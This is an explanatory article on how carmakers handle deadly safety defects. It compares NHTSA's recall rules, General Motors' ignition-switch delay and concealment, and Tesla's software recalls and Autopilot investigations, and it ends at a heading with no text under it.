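# How Companies Respond to Deadly Defects: Tesla, General Motors and Other Firms Compared

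## How a reported defect becomes a recall

A vehicle recall is the legal process by which a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the government, tells owners about it and fixes it free of charge. After people have died, some companies change the product within weeks, while others study the fault for years with the cars still on the road. General Motors took years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, whereas Tesla can alter its cars overnight by sending them new software. The apparent contrast raises the question of whether companies act because of lawsuits, regulators, the share price or the cost of the repair. Operators of driverless cars and developers of AI systems now face a similar choice about how soon to act.

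Anyone comparing how quickly companies respond to defects first has to choose which time period to measure, because the American recall procedure has several.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the recall process under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, NHTSA's booklet for car owners, defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. This includes steering parts that snap, but not rusty body panels or broken air conditioners. A vehicle that fails a federal safety standard also needs a recall, even if it has no safety defect.

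The legal threshold for a defect is lower than most people would guess. In a bulletin on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) summarised decades of court rulings on what makes a defect. The number of failures has to be more than trivial, but it need not be a large share of the vehicles. Nobody has to know the engineering cause. Misuse by owners is no excuse if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen it, which matters a good deal for software that steers while a human is supposed to be watching. Nobody has to have been hurt, either. In a case about carburetors that could start engine fires, the court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries was unreasonable.

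### From complaint to repair

The first sign of a defect is usually a crash report, a warranty claim or a complaint, which may reach the company, the regulator or both. NHTSA receives more than 6,000 complaints a month, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Manufacturers must also send it "early warning" data every quarter, including claims that a defect caused a death or injury. For warranty claims and customer complaints, NHTSA gets totals for each component, while the company has the individual files, so the company normally knows more.

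The company then investigates, and the rules set no fixed number of days for this stage. The first hard deadline comes afterwards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a manufacturer must report to NHTSA within five working days after a defect "has been determined to be safety related". Read literally, this lets the company decide when the five days begin. NHTSA reads the duty more strictly. In an October 2021 letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) said the period starts when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, and cited a 1987 federal court decision, *United States v. General Motors Corp.* The stricter reading prevents a company from postponing the deadline indefinitely by delaying its decision, but someone must then prove, years later, when the company should have known. General Motors broke the five-day rule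 over its ignition switches at the end of a much longer delay.

The initial report needs only the manufacturer's name, the vehicles affected and a description of the defect, and the rest can follow. The most useful part for comparing companies is a chronology of the main events behind the decision, which must summarise the warranty claims and field reports and give the dates they arrived. The manufacturer writes this chronology itself and may start it at a point that suits the company.

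The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022) requires a manufacturer to notify owners by first-class mail within 60 days of reporting a defect. The manufacturer must notify dealers within three business days if the threat is immediate and substantial and the notice is sent electronically. Dealers may not deliver an affected new vehicle until it has been repaired. If no remedy exists yet, the manufacturer sends owners a warning first and a second letter when the repair is ready, so a car can be under recall for months before it can be fixed.

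The remedy may be a repair, a replacement or a refund less depreciation, and owners do not have to accept it. Manufacturers report for six quarters how many vehicles they have repaired. These reports are used to calculate the completion rate, which is the share of recalled vehicles that have received the remedy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the average rate for NHTSA recalls at about 70 percent within 18 months in *NHTSA Has Options to Improve the Safety Defect Recall Process* (2011). That figure is old, and it counts every repair carried out, whether or not the repair worked.

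### What NHTSA can investigate, order and fine

Most complaints never lead to a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but had only 88 formal investigations under way. No set number of complaints triggers an investigation. Analysts place each suspected hazard on a grid of severity against frequency. In NHTSA's published sample grid, a potentially fatal fault that gives the driver no warning is rated red at four of the five frequency levels and yellow at the lowest. A fault that causes only minor injuries is green at every level except the highest.

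The formal stages have different purposes, but news reports often confuse them. The target times below come from NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, which lists none for the last two stages.

| Stage | What NHTSA examines | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | Whether to open an investigation that a member of the public has requested | 4 months |
| Preliminary evaluation | Whether a suspected defect poses an unreasonable risk, using the manufacturer's answers to a formal request for information | 8 months |
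| Engineering analysis | The same question in more depth, with tests, inspections and sometimes data from other manufacturers | 18 months |
| Recall query | Whether an earlier recall reached owners properly and gave them an adequate remedy in reasonable time | 8 months |
| Audit query | Whether a manufacturer files its early-warning data as the rules require | None listed |
| Timeliness query | Whether a manufacturer reported a defect on time | None listed |

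A suspected defect can go through a preliminary evaluation and then an engineering analysis. If NHTSA's time target for each stage starts when that stage opens, the two stages can take more than two years in total and still be on time.

When the evidence is strong and the manufacturer still has not acted, a panel of NHTSA experts reviews the case and the agency sends a recall request letter. If the company refuses, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall. The company can fight the order in federal court, where NHTSA bears the burden of proof. In the meantime, the company may have to write to owners to tell them that NHTSA has found a defect and that the company is contesting the decision.

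Cases rarely get that far. NHTSA officials told GAO that manufacturers had conducted every safety-defect recall of passenger vehicles since 2000 voluntarily. NHTSA labels a voluntary recall "influenced" if the company acted at the agency's urging during or after an investigation, and "uninfluenced" otherwise. But NHTSA also says its informal discussions with manufacturers have led to many recalls without an investigation. An uninfluenced recall may therefore still have begun with the agency, so the label is a poor measure of a company's goodwill.

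A manufacturer that breaks the reporting or recall rules faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation, according to eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (as of August 2026). Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, and the maximum for a related series is $139,356,994. A company that refuses to give NHTSA information faces up to $27,874 a day, with the same maximum. One that knowingly certifies a false report as accurate faces up to $6,823 a day, with a maximum of $1,364,624. Agencies normally raise these limits every year with inflation, but they did not for 2026. STARS Hazmat's *PHMSA Civil Penalty Amounts Will Not Increase for 2026* (2026), which covers another transport agency, explains that the calculation requires the October 2025 price index, which was not produced because of a government shutdown.

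The cap on the fine matters more than the rate, because at $27,874 a vehicle a company reaches the cap at about 5,000 vehicles, and further vehicles add nothing to the fine. For a million cars, the maximum fine is about $139 per car, which is less than many repairs cost. The company must still carry out the recall after paying the fine, so all it gains by stalling is the delay and the savings on cars that are scrapped before anyone repairs them. Still, in the biggest cases, this fine alone probably doesn't make companies hurry.

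### Software updates and the word "recall"

An over-the-air update is new software that a manufacturer sends to a vehicle wirelessly. NHTSA has treated software and updates to it as motor vehicle equipment since at least 2016, so a fault in code can be a safety defect, just as a cracked wheel can.

Not every software update is a recall. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, describes updates and recalls as overlapping categories. A manufacturer that sends software to correct an unreasonable risk is conducting a recall, but it is only updating its cars if the software improves a system that was already reasonably safe or changes something unrelated to safety. Some recalls, such as one to replace a steering part, are not updates. Whether an update is also a recall depends on the risk that existed before the fix, which manufacturers and regulators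 tend to disagree about.

In late September 2021, Tesla sent out software that helped cars on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. NHTSA was already investigating Autopilot, and Tesla filed no recall. On October 12, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that any manufacturer whose update mitigates an unreasonable risk must file a timely recall notice. It asked what events had led to the update, whether Tesla would file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. The agency posted the letter on its website the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). NHTSA did not decide in the letter whether the update had corrected a defect.

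A Tesla update on October 23 caused false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla follows NHTSA guidelines and issues recall* reported that Tesla noticed the problem within hours and fixed it the same day. The recall notice for nearly 12,000 cars appeared several days later.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objects to calling a software update a recall. In September 2022, when Tesla had to correct the power windows of 1.1 million cars, he called the terminology "outdated & inaccurate" for what was a "tiny over-the-air software update", and added that he knew of no injuries. *Tesla's recall that wasn't* (Hetzner, 2022) largely took his side. *An engineering professor warned that people trust self-driving technology so much* (Bove, 2023) reported that Musk called using the word for a software update "anachronistic and just flat wrong" in February 2023,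 on the day Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving software might cause crashes.

The word "recall" can mislead, because most people picture a trip to the dealer. Smith has distinguished "physical" from "virtual" recalls since 2012. He expects virtual ones to reach nearly 100 percent of vehicles, and he finds the rule about posting letters "a tad anachronistic" when the fix has already arrived. But the legal duty depends on the danger, not on how the company repairs the fault. A lack of injuries doesn't remove that duty, because the law aims to catch defects before they hurt someone. Smith also warns that a software fix for a hardware problem on Boeing's 737 MAX introduced a new problem.

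The legal side has the stronger argument, partly for a practical reason. The recall process produces a public chronology, notice to owners and completion reports, and it gives NHTSA a case it can reopen if the remedy fails. When a company quietly sends an update instead, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it made its cars safer sooner than any rival or hid a defect. Calling software recalls something else would do no harm as long as companies still had to produce the same paperwork.

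### Five dates for comparing companies

Since a single figure for "speed" hides so much, it helps to separate five dates.

The first warning is the earliest report, complaint, crash or test result that pointed to the fault, no matter who received it. Company awareness comes when people responsible for safety connect such reports with a possible defect, which can be much later if the reports are spread across different departments. The defect decision is the company's conclusion that it must recall the product. The time to recall is the interval from awareness to decision, and most of the argument about incentives concerns this interval. A company's chronology usually gives all three dates, though lawsuits and outside inquiries sometimes lead to earlier dates for the first two.

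The fourth date, remedy delivered, is when most of the affected vehicles have the fix. A software fix can reach them within days of the decision, or even before the recall notice, as in October 2021. If a supplier has yet to make the part, delivery can take a year or more. The fifth date, remedy shown to work, is the hardest to find because companies don't have to include it in ordinary recall reports. The evidence has to come from tests, later crash records or a recall query, and often nobody has gathered it. A blank there means it is not known whether the remedy works, and should not count as a failure.

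An invented case shows how far the intervals can diverge. Suppose a carmaker's lane-keeping software sometimes steers towards roadside barriers.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2022 | First warning: a driver reports a crash | – |
| March 1, 2022 | Awareness: engineers link three crashes to the software | 7 weeks |
| June 3, 2024 | Decision: after long blaming inattentive drivers, the company decides to recall | 27 months |
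| June 17, 2024 | Remedy delivered: 98 percent of the cars have new software | 2 weeks |
| April 2026 | Remedy shown to work: after more crashes, a recall query and a second update, crash records show that the problem has stopped | 22 months |

The company could truthfully advertise that it fixed nearly every car within two weeks of its decision. A rival with a faulty brake bolt might decide in a month and then need a year to make the parts. The rival would be much faster to recall its cars but much slower to fix them. Part of the difference in repair time exists because replacing a bolt takes longer than updating software, and that part is weak evidence of how much either company cares about its customers' lives.

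## General Motors and the ignition switch: what the inquiries found

General Motors was slower to recognize and act on its ignition switch defect than to make and fit new switches, which were small mechanical parts. It spent more than seven years treating the fault as something other than a safety defect, then took another 20 months to recall the cars after its own staff knew it was one.

Two inquiries reconstructed the delay. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor and the chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to conduct the first, and he reported in mid-2014. Federal prosecutors in New York conducted the second and reached a deferred prosecution agreement with GM in September 2015. They agreed to drop criminal charges after three years if GM kept the agreement's terms, and GM admitted to a long statement of facts, with dates, which prosecutors filed with the U.S. Department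 of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The two accounts agree on most of the events but characterize them differently.

### A key that turned too easily

When an ignition key is in the "Run" position, the engine and the electrical systems work. In "Accessory" or "Off", the engine stops. A spring and a small plunger inside the switch hold the key in Run. GM specified that moving the key from Run to Accessory should take a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres, about what a 300-gram weight exerts at the end of a five-centimetre arm. The switch in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related small cars needed less, so a driver's knee could turn the key, and a heavy key ring made this more likely.

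The key's design made the problem worse because its head had a slot for the key ring, although a round hole would have been enough. The ring could slide to one end of the slot and pull on the key with more leverage.

When the switch slipped, the engine stalled and the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes. The module that senses a crash and fires the airbags also lost power, so a single fault could make a crash more likely and disable the frontal airbags just before it.

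### From approval to recall

The supplier tested early versions of the switch in 2001 and early 2002 and repeatedly scored them "Not OK" on torque. It warned GM that fixing the torque could strain other components, cause delay and raise costs. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the part, told the supplier to "maintain present course". He was also struggling with the switch's electrical system and signed one email "tired of the switch from hell", according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*. The Ion went on sale with the switch in 2002, and the Cobalt in 2004.

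Drivers complained of stalling almost at once. In November 2004, GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into changing the design for new cars. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice GM sent to dealers while that inquiry was open, which attributed the problem to low torque and mentioned a possible "stall". GM told dealers to suggest that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains, but sent nothing to the customers themselves.

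The engineers closed the first inquiry in March 2005 without changing anything, saying that none of the fixes was "an acceptable business case". In a second inquiry, opened in May, they decided to give the 2007 Cobalt a key with a hole instead of a slot, but then dropped the idea. The change would have cost less than a dollar a car, and GM later admitted that it would have significantly reduced the shutoffs.

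Journalists test-driving the Cobalt had the same trouble. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove one around a company car park to test this, and one of them rubbed her jeans against the key fob, Insurance Journal reported. They found that a knee could easily switch the car off. GM then told a newspaper it did not believe this was a safety issue. A writer at the Cleveland Plain Dealer thought it "pretty funny" that anyone could pretend it wasn't. Later that year GM sent dealers a formal bulletin and offered key inserts to owners who complained. About 430 customers received an insert over the next nine years.

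In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorised a switch with a longer plunger and much higher torque for new cars. He kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the new switch from the old one without taking it apart. GM left the cars already on the road as they were. One engineer wrote that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea" when GM finally changed the slot in the key to a hole for the 2010 Cobalt.

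People outside GM were the first to link a fatal crash to the switch and the airbags. In October 2006, two teenagers died in Wisconsin when their Cobalt crashed and its airbags did not deploy. Keith Young, a state trooper, found the ignition in the Accessory position. He then found five complaints to the regulator about Cobalts that had stalled on the road, along with a bulletin GM had sent to dealers. In February 2007, he reported that the switch position appeared to have disabled the airbags. An Indiana University team that also studied the crash reached the same conclusion that April.

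GM did not confirm the ignition switch defect until 2012, five years after one of its engineers began tracking airbag failures in the Cobalt. The company's lawyers pressed for a proper investigation in July 2011, but it had made little progress by the following March. A group of engineers then visited a salvage yard, where one of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for fish-weighing scales to measure the force. On a second visit with better equipment, on May 22, 2012, engineers confirmed that the force needed to turn the key was below GM's specification in most of the cars from model years 2003 to 2007.

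Over the next year and a half, GM staff met at long intervals to discuss the remedy and why newer cars seemed unaffected. The answer came in April 2013, when a lawyer suing over a woman's death in Georgia showed DeGiorgio X-ray photographs of two switches with plungers of different lengths. DeGiorgio denied knowing of any change, but the next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. GM settled the case in August for $5 million. In October it obtained the supplier's record of the 2006 change, and on November 5 it put the matter into its formal recall process. Three planned dates for a decision then passed without one.

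GM's vice presidents decided on a recall on January 31, 2014, and the company told NHTSA on February 7, exactly five working days later. GM met the legal deadline if it is counted from that formal decision, but was about 20 months late if it is counted from when its staff knew of the defect.

| Possible starting point | Time until the decision of January 31, 2014 |
|---|---|
| First known death in an Ion whose airbags failed to fire, July 2004 | 9½ years |
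| GM executives confirm that a knee can switch off a Cobalt, June 2005 | 8 years 7 months |
| Wisconsin trooper links the switch to the airbags, February 2007 | almost 7 years |
| GM's tests confirm low torque, May 22, 2012 | 20 months |
| The matter enters GM's formal recall process, November 5, 2013 | 87 days |

The first row is the least certain, because the Ion's crash recorder could not store data after a loss of power.

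### Why it took so long

Anton Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 people and collected more than 41 million documents. His account to the Senate, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), traced the delay to a mistake in 2004 and 2005. Engineers knew that the cars stalled on the road but considered this an inconvenience to customers because a driver could still, with effort, steer to the roadside. "Amazingly", he said, the people investigating the Cobalt did not understand that its airbags would fail when the key turned to Accessory. Once they had classified the fault as a convenience issue, nobody treated it as urgent.

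NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify any real decision-maker. Staff had names for the resulting habits: the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that no one intended to carry out, and the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at somebody else.

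Information about the defect was divided among GM's departments. GM had an electronic copy of the Wisconsin trooper's report in 2007, yet none of the engineers investigating the switch recalled seeing it before 2014. The lawyers knew about the crashes from claims. By 2011 outside counsel had warned them that a jury might award punitive damages, which can far exceed a victim's losses. In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. They replied that the engineers were looking for a solution, and the new lawyer took this to mean that the legal department had done all it could.

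The unchanged part number only partly explains the delay, although Fortune (2014) blamed it for holding up the investigation by seven years. It did mislead people. When a GM investigator asked DeGiorgio in 2009 whether the switch had changed, he said it had not, at least in any way that mattered to the investigation. He has since said he does not remember authorising the change. But other GM engineers knew of the change, and a company note from March 2007 recorded it. The trooper worked out what had happened without knowing about the change. From May 2012 GM also knew that the older cars had weak switches, so it could have recalled them while it continued to investigate the newer ones.

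The explanation that GM acted out of ignorance has a similar weakness, because GM could have seen a hazard without understanding its airbags. In the first inquiry, the Cobalt's own performance manager argued that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem and should be fixed whatever the cost, but he lost the argument. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts over an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. The faulty switch also disabled power steering, along with other systems. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) adds that GM had lost a court case in 1976 over a part whose failure made cars stop running, and that manufacturers had carried out more than 300 recalls for stalling. The center is an advocacy group and a fierce critic of GM, but its argument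 on this point is the stronger one.

### Where the two accounts differ on cost

Valukas acknowledged that GM's committees had debated whether each possible fix was worth the money. He attributed this to the original mistake of not realising that safety was at stake. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, later said publicly that he had found no evidence of any employee trading off safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*.

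According to the prosecutors' statement, which GM signed, engineers decided in 2005 that the switch was not a safety concern and then turned down the fixes, "citing cost and other factors". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* quotes Christy Goldsmith Romero, who policed the government's bailout money, as saying that GM could have improved the key for less than a dollar and "chose not to because of the cost". Her remark leaves out the engineers' earlier misjudgment of the danger.

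The main disagreement concerns the period after spring 2012, when GM's staff no longer had that excuse. GM admitted that, before announcing anything, some of them wanted an affordable remedy that would appeal to consumers, enough parts in stock, and a complete explanation for NHTSA and the public. According to the formal charges, they feared harm to the company's business. They were trying to avoid a messy and embarrassing recall rather than save the price of a key, and they put avoiding it ahead of warning people who were still driving the cars.

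Business interests may also have shaped the earlier mistake. In 2005 GM employees were meeting NHTSA officials to persuade them that stalling was not necessarily a safety defect, which gave the company a reason not to conclude that stalling was a safety defect in its newest small car. Neither inquiry found a document in which someone weighed lives against dollars, but such a document would be surprising if GM saved money by never classing the fault as dangerous.

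### "No cover-up" and what GM admitted

Valukas testified under oath in June 2014 that he had found no evidence of a cover-up involving the Cobalt. He defined a cover-up as knowing that information concerned safety and deliberately concealing it (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

Fifteen months later GM admitted facts that are hard to reconcile with that. The first is that a senior manager ordered the word "stall" left out of the bulletin that replaced the dealer notice of February 2005, because he did not want to attract NHTSA's attention. The notice had used the word, and he knew that customers would too. As a result, a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. This may still not count under Valukas's definition, since the manager apparently did not think that the fault was dangerous, but most people would call it hiding something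 from the regulator.

From spring 2012 some GM staff knew that the ignition switch had a safety defect, and they took steps to keep it "offline", outside the normal recall process. In October 2012 GM officials, including the safety director, who knew about the switch, went to Washington and told NHTSA that the company handled recalls methodically. They returned in November 2013 with slides showing that GM's average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall had fallen from 160 days in 2008 to 84 days in 2012. By then GM had been formally investigating the Cobalt for about 804 days. Between 2012 and 2013, roughly 800 people bought used cars with the faulty switch under a GM programme that certified the ignition and keys as safe.

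Prosecutors charged GM with scheming to conceal the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud over the used cars. GM accepted the facts but did not plead guilty, and no jury heard the case. According to Bloomberg (2015), prosecutors charged no individuals. The law limited what they could charge, because Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect. They had to show that GM had broken some other law. "We apply the laws as we find them," said Preet Bharara, the US attorney in charge, as Courthouse News reported. The duty to report also fell on the company, and no employee had the authority to tell NHTSA about a defect before the committee of vice presidents had voted.

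That legal focus left most of the harm outside the charges. The dates suggest that only one of the 15 deaths GM had acknowledged by 2015 came after spring 2012, that of a 23-year-old man in Quebec in June 2013. The other 14 people died while GM was, on either account, misjudging the fault. Only the 20-month concealment was a crime, but the years of misclassification matter more for preventing similar cases.

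Each inquiry also had limits. GM asked Valukas to find out why the recall took so long, and he left it to others to decide whether anyone was culpable and which crashes the switch had caused. He could ask GM's employees anything, but he could not compel outsiders to talk, and none of the plaintiffs' lawyers he wrote to replied. The Center for Auto Safety called the result "an elaborate whitewash". It complained that he had set aside 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA on the recalled models, and had never found out who chose the short plunger in 2001, when a safer long one had already been designed.

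His independence is also open to question. Jenner & Block was already one of GM's outside law firms when it took on the inquiry. By 2015 Valukas and two of his colleagues were GM's defence lawyers in the same matter, and the prosecutors addressed their agreement to them. He documented a great deal that embarrassed GM, and later admissions confirmed much of it. His conclusion that there was no cover-up warrants more caution, because GM badly needed it.

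The statement of facts carries more weight than a company's own account because prosecutors can threaten charges and the agreement bars GM from contradicting what it admitted. But the text was negotiated. It contains what was needed to support two charges and leaves many people's motives unexplained. It is also not fully independent of Valukas's work. Prosecutors praised GM for passing them a steady flow of facts from its internal investigation, which is part of the reason the two documents agree where they do.

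### Why the death counts differ

Three figures are in common use, and they count different things.

In June 2014 Barra gave Congress GM's figure of 13 deaths, and by September 2015 the company had acknowledged 15. Both figures come from GM's own count, which the statement of facts describes as deaths in crashes where the switch "may have caused or contributed to" the failure of a frontal airbag. That count excludes people who died because the car stalled and the driver lost control, if the airbags were not at issue. It seems to exclude the woman in the Georgia lawsuit, whose case exposed the change of part, because her family's claim was about the steering. The Justice Department's press release says that the switch "caused" the 15 deaths, which goes further than the statement of facts GM signed.

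The figure of 124 is the number of deaths for which GM's compensation fund accepted claims. GM set up the fund under Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who specialises in such schemes. Feinberg set the criteria himself and could accept victims whom GM had not identified. Barra described the programme as an alternative to going to court, so an accepted claim was a decision to pay, not a court's finding about the cause of a crash. The fund rejected most of the claims it received, and its total does not include deaths whose families never applied.

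The true number of people the switch killed is unknown. Counts of 13 or 15 are almost certainly too low, because they leave out a kind of death that the fault could plainly cause. The figure of 124 is a better guide to the scale of the harm, though it may include some crashes that would have been fatal anyway.

### What NHTSA missed

GM withheld information from NHTSA, but the agency already had much of the evidence. In September 2014 the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded that NHTSA could have identified a potential defect as early as 2007 (*Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2014). By then the agency had the Wisconsin trooper's report. It had also commissioned three investigations of Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had not deployed. One of these explained the ignition theory, but nobody followed it up.

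In spring 2007, NHTSA officials told GM they were worried about the number of airbag complaints in Cobalts and Ions. That prompted GM to start tracking the crashes, but the agency did not press the matter. NHTSA had also agreed with GM that a stall was not necessarily a safety issue.

The committee found much the same failings at the regulator as Valukas had found at the company: poor sharing of information, little accountability and a weak grasp of how modern cars worked. NHTSA officials, for example, had expected the airbags to stay ready for about 60 seconds after an engine stopped, but GM later put the figure at 150 milliseconds. Anyone who believed the 60-second figure had little reason to suspect that a switch slipping moments before a crash had disabled the airbags.

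The committee's Republican majority had some political interest in faulting an agency run by a Democratic administration, and NHTSA answered that GM had withheld critical information. The committee's criticism of NHTSA and NHTSA's criticism of GM both hold up. As late as July 2013, an NHTSA official accused GM of being "slow to act" on safety defects in general, but the agency still did not know about the ignition switch defect. A regulator that depends on companies' reports can recognize that a company is slow to address defects without knowing about a particular one.

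### What GM paid

GM disciplined five employees and dismissed 15 others. NAFUSA reported that those dismissed included a senior product-liability lawyer and the vice president for regulatory affairs. Valukas cleared Barra and the general counsel because he found that neither had known of the switch problem in time. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat at the House hearing, found it alarming in itself that top executives might not have known about such a defect.

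GM forfeited $900 million to the government under the 2015 agreement. It expected to pay out more than $600 million through the compensation fund, according to Just Auto. It had already paid NHTSA $35 million, the maximum civil penalty at the time for reporting a defect late. The better key would have cost less than a dollar, while the civil penalty comes to about $14 for each of the 2.59 million recalled cars and the three sums together to about $590.

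In hindsight, the better key would have saved money, but the engineers who rejected it in 2005 were responsible for a new model's budget, and the costs of the defect came a decade later and fell on other people. Strictly speaking, they fell on a different company, because GM had gone through bankruptcy in 2009, and the new GM stated in the agreement that it did not accept responsibility for what the old one had done. The largest payment also depended on GM's conduct after 2012. If GM had recalled the cars within days of the salvage-yard tests, the government could not have charged it with 20 months of concealment, and the earlier years might have cost it little beyond lawsuits and a civil penalty.

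### Whether GM changed

Barra promised Congress that GM would change. The company appointed a vice president for vehicle safety, added 35 safety investigators and started a "Speak Up for Safety" programme to encourage employees to report problems. Barra also reversed the judgement that had caused the trouble by having GM treat stalls caused by a defect in the car as a safety issue.

GM soon had a chance to apply the new rule to a fault first reported years earlier. In October 2005, an employee was driving a Chevrolet Impala home when she hit a pothole at 45 miles per hour and the ignition slipped out of Run. She warned colleagues by email that this was a serious safety problem, suggested a switch with a stronger detent, and wrote that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled the Impala and other models, more than three million cars in all, on June 16, 2014, almost nine years after her email.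 But it did so without knowing of any deaths from the fault, which in the past it would probably have called an annoyance. By then GM had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles.

These recalls are good evidence that GM had changed its rule, but weaker evidence of new habits, because GM was clearing a backlog while prosecutors and both houses of Congress watched. Almost any company would err on the side of recalling too much in those circumstances. Even the first ignition recall, in February 2014, had left out the Ion and other models with the same switch. Press criticism led GM to add them less than three weeks later. DeGette told Barra that, according to a source close to GM, the dismissals had only made employees more afraid for their jobs. If so, the firings may have discouraged some of the reports that Barra wanted.

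The agreement with prosecutors provided for an outside monitor, and in October 2015 the government approved Bart Schwartz, a former prosecutor, for the role. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company* lists his four tasks: to review how GM corrected earlier safety statements, whether it passed information from lawsuits to the people who decided on recalls, whether it followed its own recall procedures, and how it dealt with known defects in certified used cars. The second task addressed GM's failure to pass on such information about the Cobalt.

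The agreement did not let the monitor judge whether a recall decision was right, and his regular reports went to GM and the prosecutors and did not have to be published. He could check that a possible defect had reached the proper committee, but if the committee then decided that a stalling car was merely annoying, it was not his job to overrule it. A better test of GM's habits would be a stalling fault that came to light after the monitor had left and before anyone had died. GM's driverless-car business, Cruise, later got into trouble over what it told regulators.

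## Tesla: what a decade of regulators' files shows

GM's ignition recall needed new parts, but they did not cause the delay. Tesla is a better test of whether repair costs explain delay, because it can fix many faults without parts by sending new software to its whole fleet at very little cost per car. If expensive repairs were the main reason companies stall, Tesla should be quick to decide on recalls as well as to carry them out.

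Tesla's record is mixed. It has sometimes changed its cars within weeks of an incident, but it recalled Autopilot only after more than two years of federal investigation. It took at least nine years from the first reported warning to recall cars over doors that can trap people after a crash, and it did so only in China.

### The cases behind the reputation for speed

The reputation dates from autumn 2013, when three Model S cars caught fire within six weeks. Drivers in Washington state and Tennessee had run over metal debris that damaged the battery under the floor, and a driver in Mexico had crashed at high speed. Nobody was seriously hurt. Within two weeks of the third fire, Tesla sent out software that made cars with air suspension ride higher at highway speed, to keep the battery further from the road. Musk argued that petrol cars burned far more often per mile. NHTSA opened an investigation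 that November. Tesla later announced a titanium shield and aluminium plates for the underside of its cars, and NHTSA then closed the investigation in March 2014 without finding a defect. In January 2014, Tesla had also recalled charging adapters over a separate fire risk.

Tesla released the software fix quickly, but nobody had died. The more lasting fix, a metal part, came almost six months after the first fire.

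The first well-known death involving Autopilot came on May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida. Joshua Brown's Model S was steering itself when it hit the side of a truck's trailer crossing the highway. Neither Brown nor the car braked. Tesla said this was because neither had detected the white trailer against a bright sky, and it stressed that drivers had to stay in control. About four and a half months after the crash, Tesla released software that relied more on radar to detect obstacles. The update also disabled automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings, until they parked. Musk said the radar change would probably have saved Brown.

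In March 2019 Jeremy Banner died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Model 3, also on Autopilot, drove under a trailer crossing the road. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked. Banner's car had newer hardware than Brown's, so his crash does not directly test the 2016 software. But cars on Autopilot could still fail in almost the same way two and a half years after Tesla responded.

NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation had ended in January 2017 without finding a defect. The agency reported that crash rates had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla added automatic steering. Years later, Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, obtained the data through a lawsuit and found that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records. The crash rate had gone up among the cars with complete records.

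### What accident investigators asked for

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall. In September 2017 it concluded that Brown had relied too heavily on Autopilot and that Tesla's design had let him do so. Autopilot checked on drivers mainly by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel, a poor indicator of where a driver is looking. The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention.

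At a public meeting in February 2020, the NTSB's chairman pointed out that the other five had replied and Tesla had not. The meeting was about the crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Model X steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. Soon after the crash, Tesla said that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds before impact, and that Huang had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds. The NTSB found that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

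Tesla argued that limits on where Autopilot could be used did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is suitable. This position was consistent, but it put the whole burden on the driver, whose attention was in doubt. Tesla did change how it monitored drivers. It shortened the time they could go without touching the wheel before a warning, and in May 2021 it began using a camera inside some cars to check their attention. In October 2021, the NTSB's new chair was still asking Tesla to act on the 2017 recommendations.

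### The investigation that led to a recall

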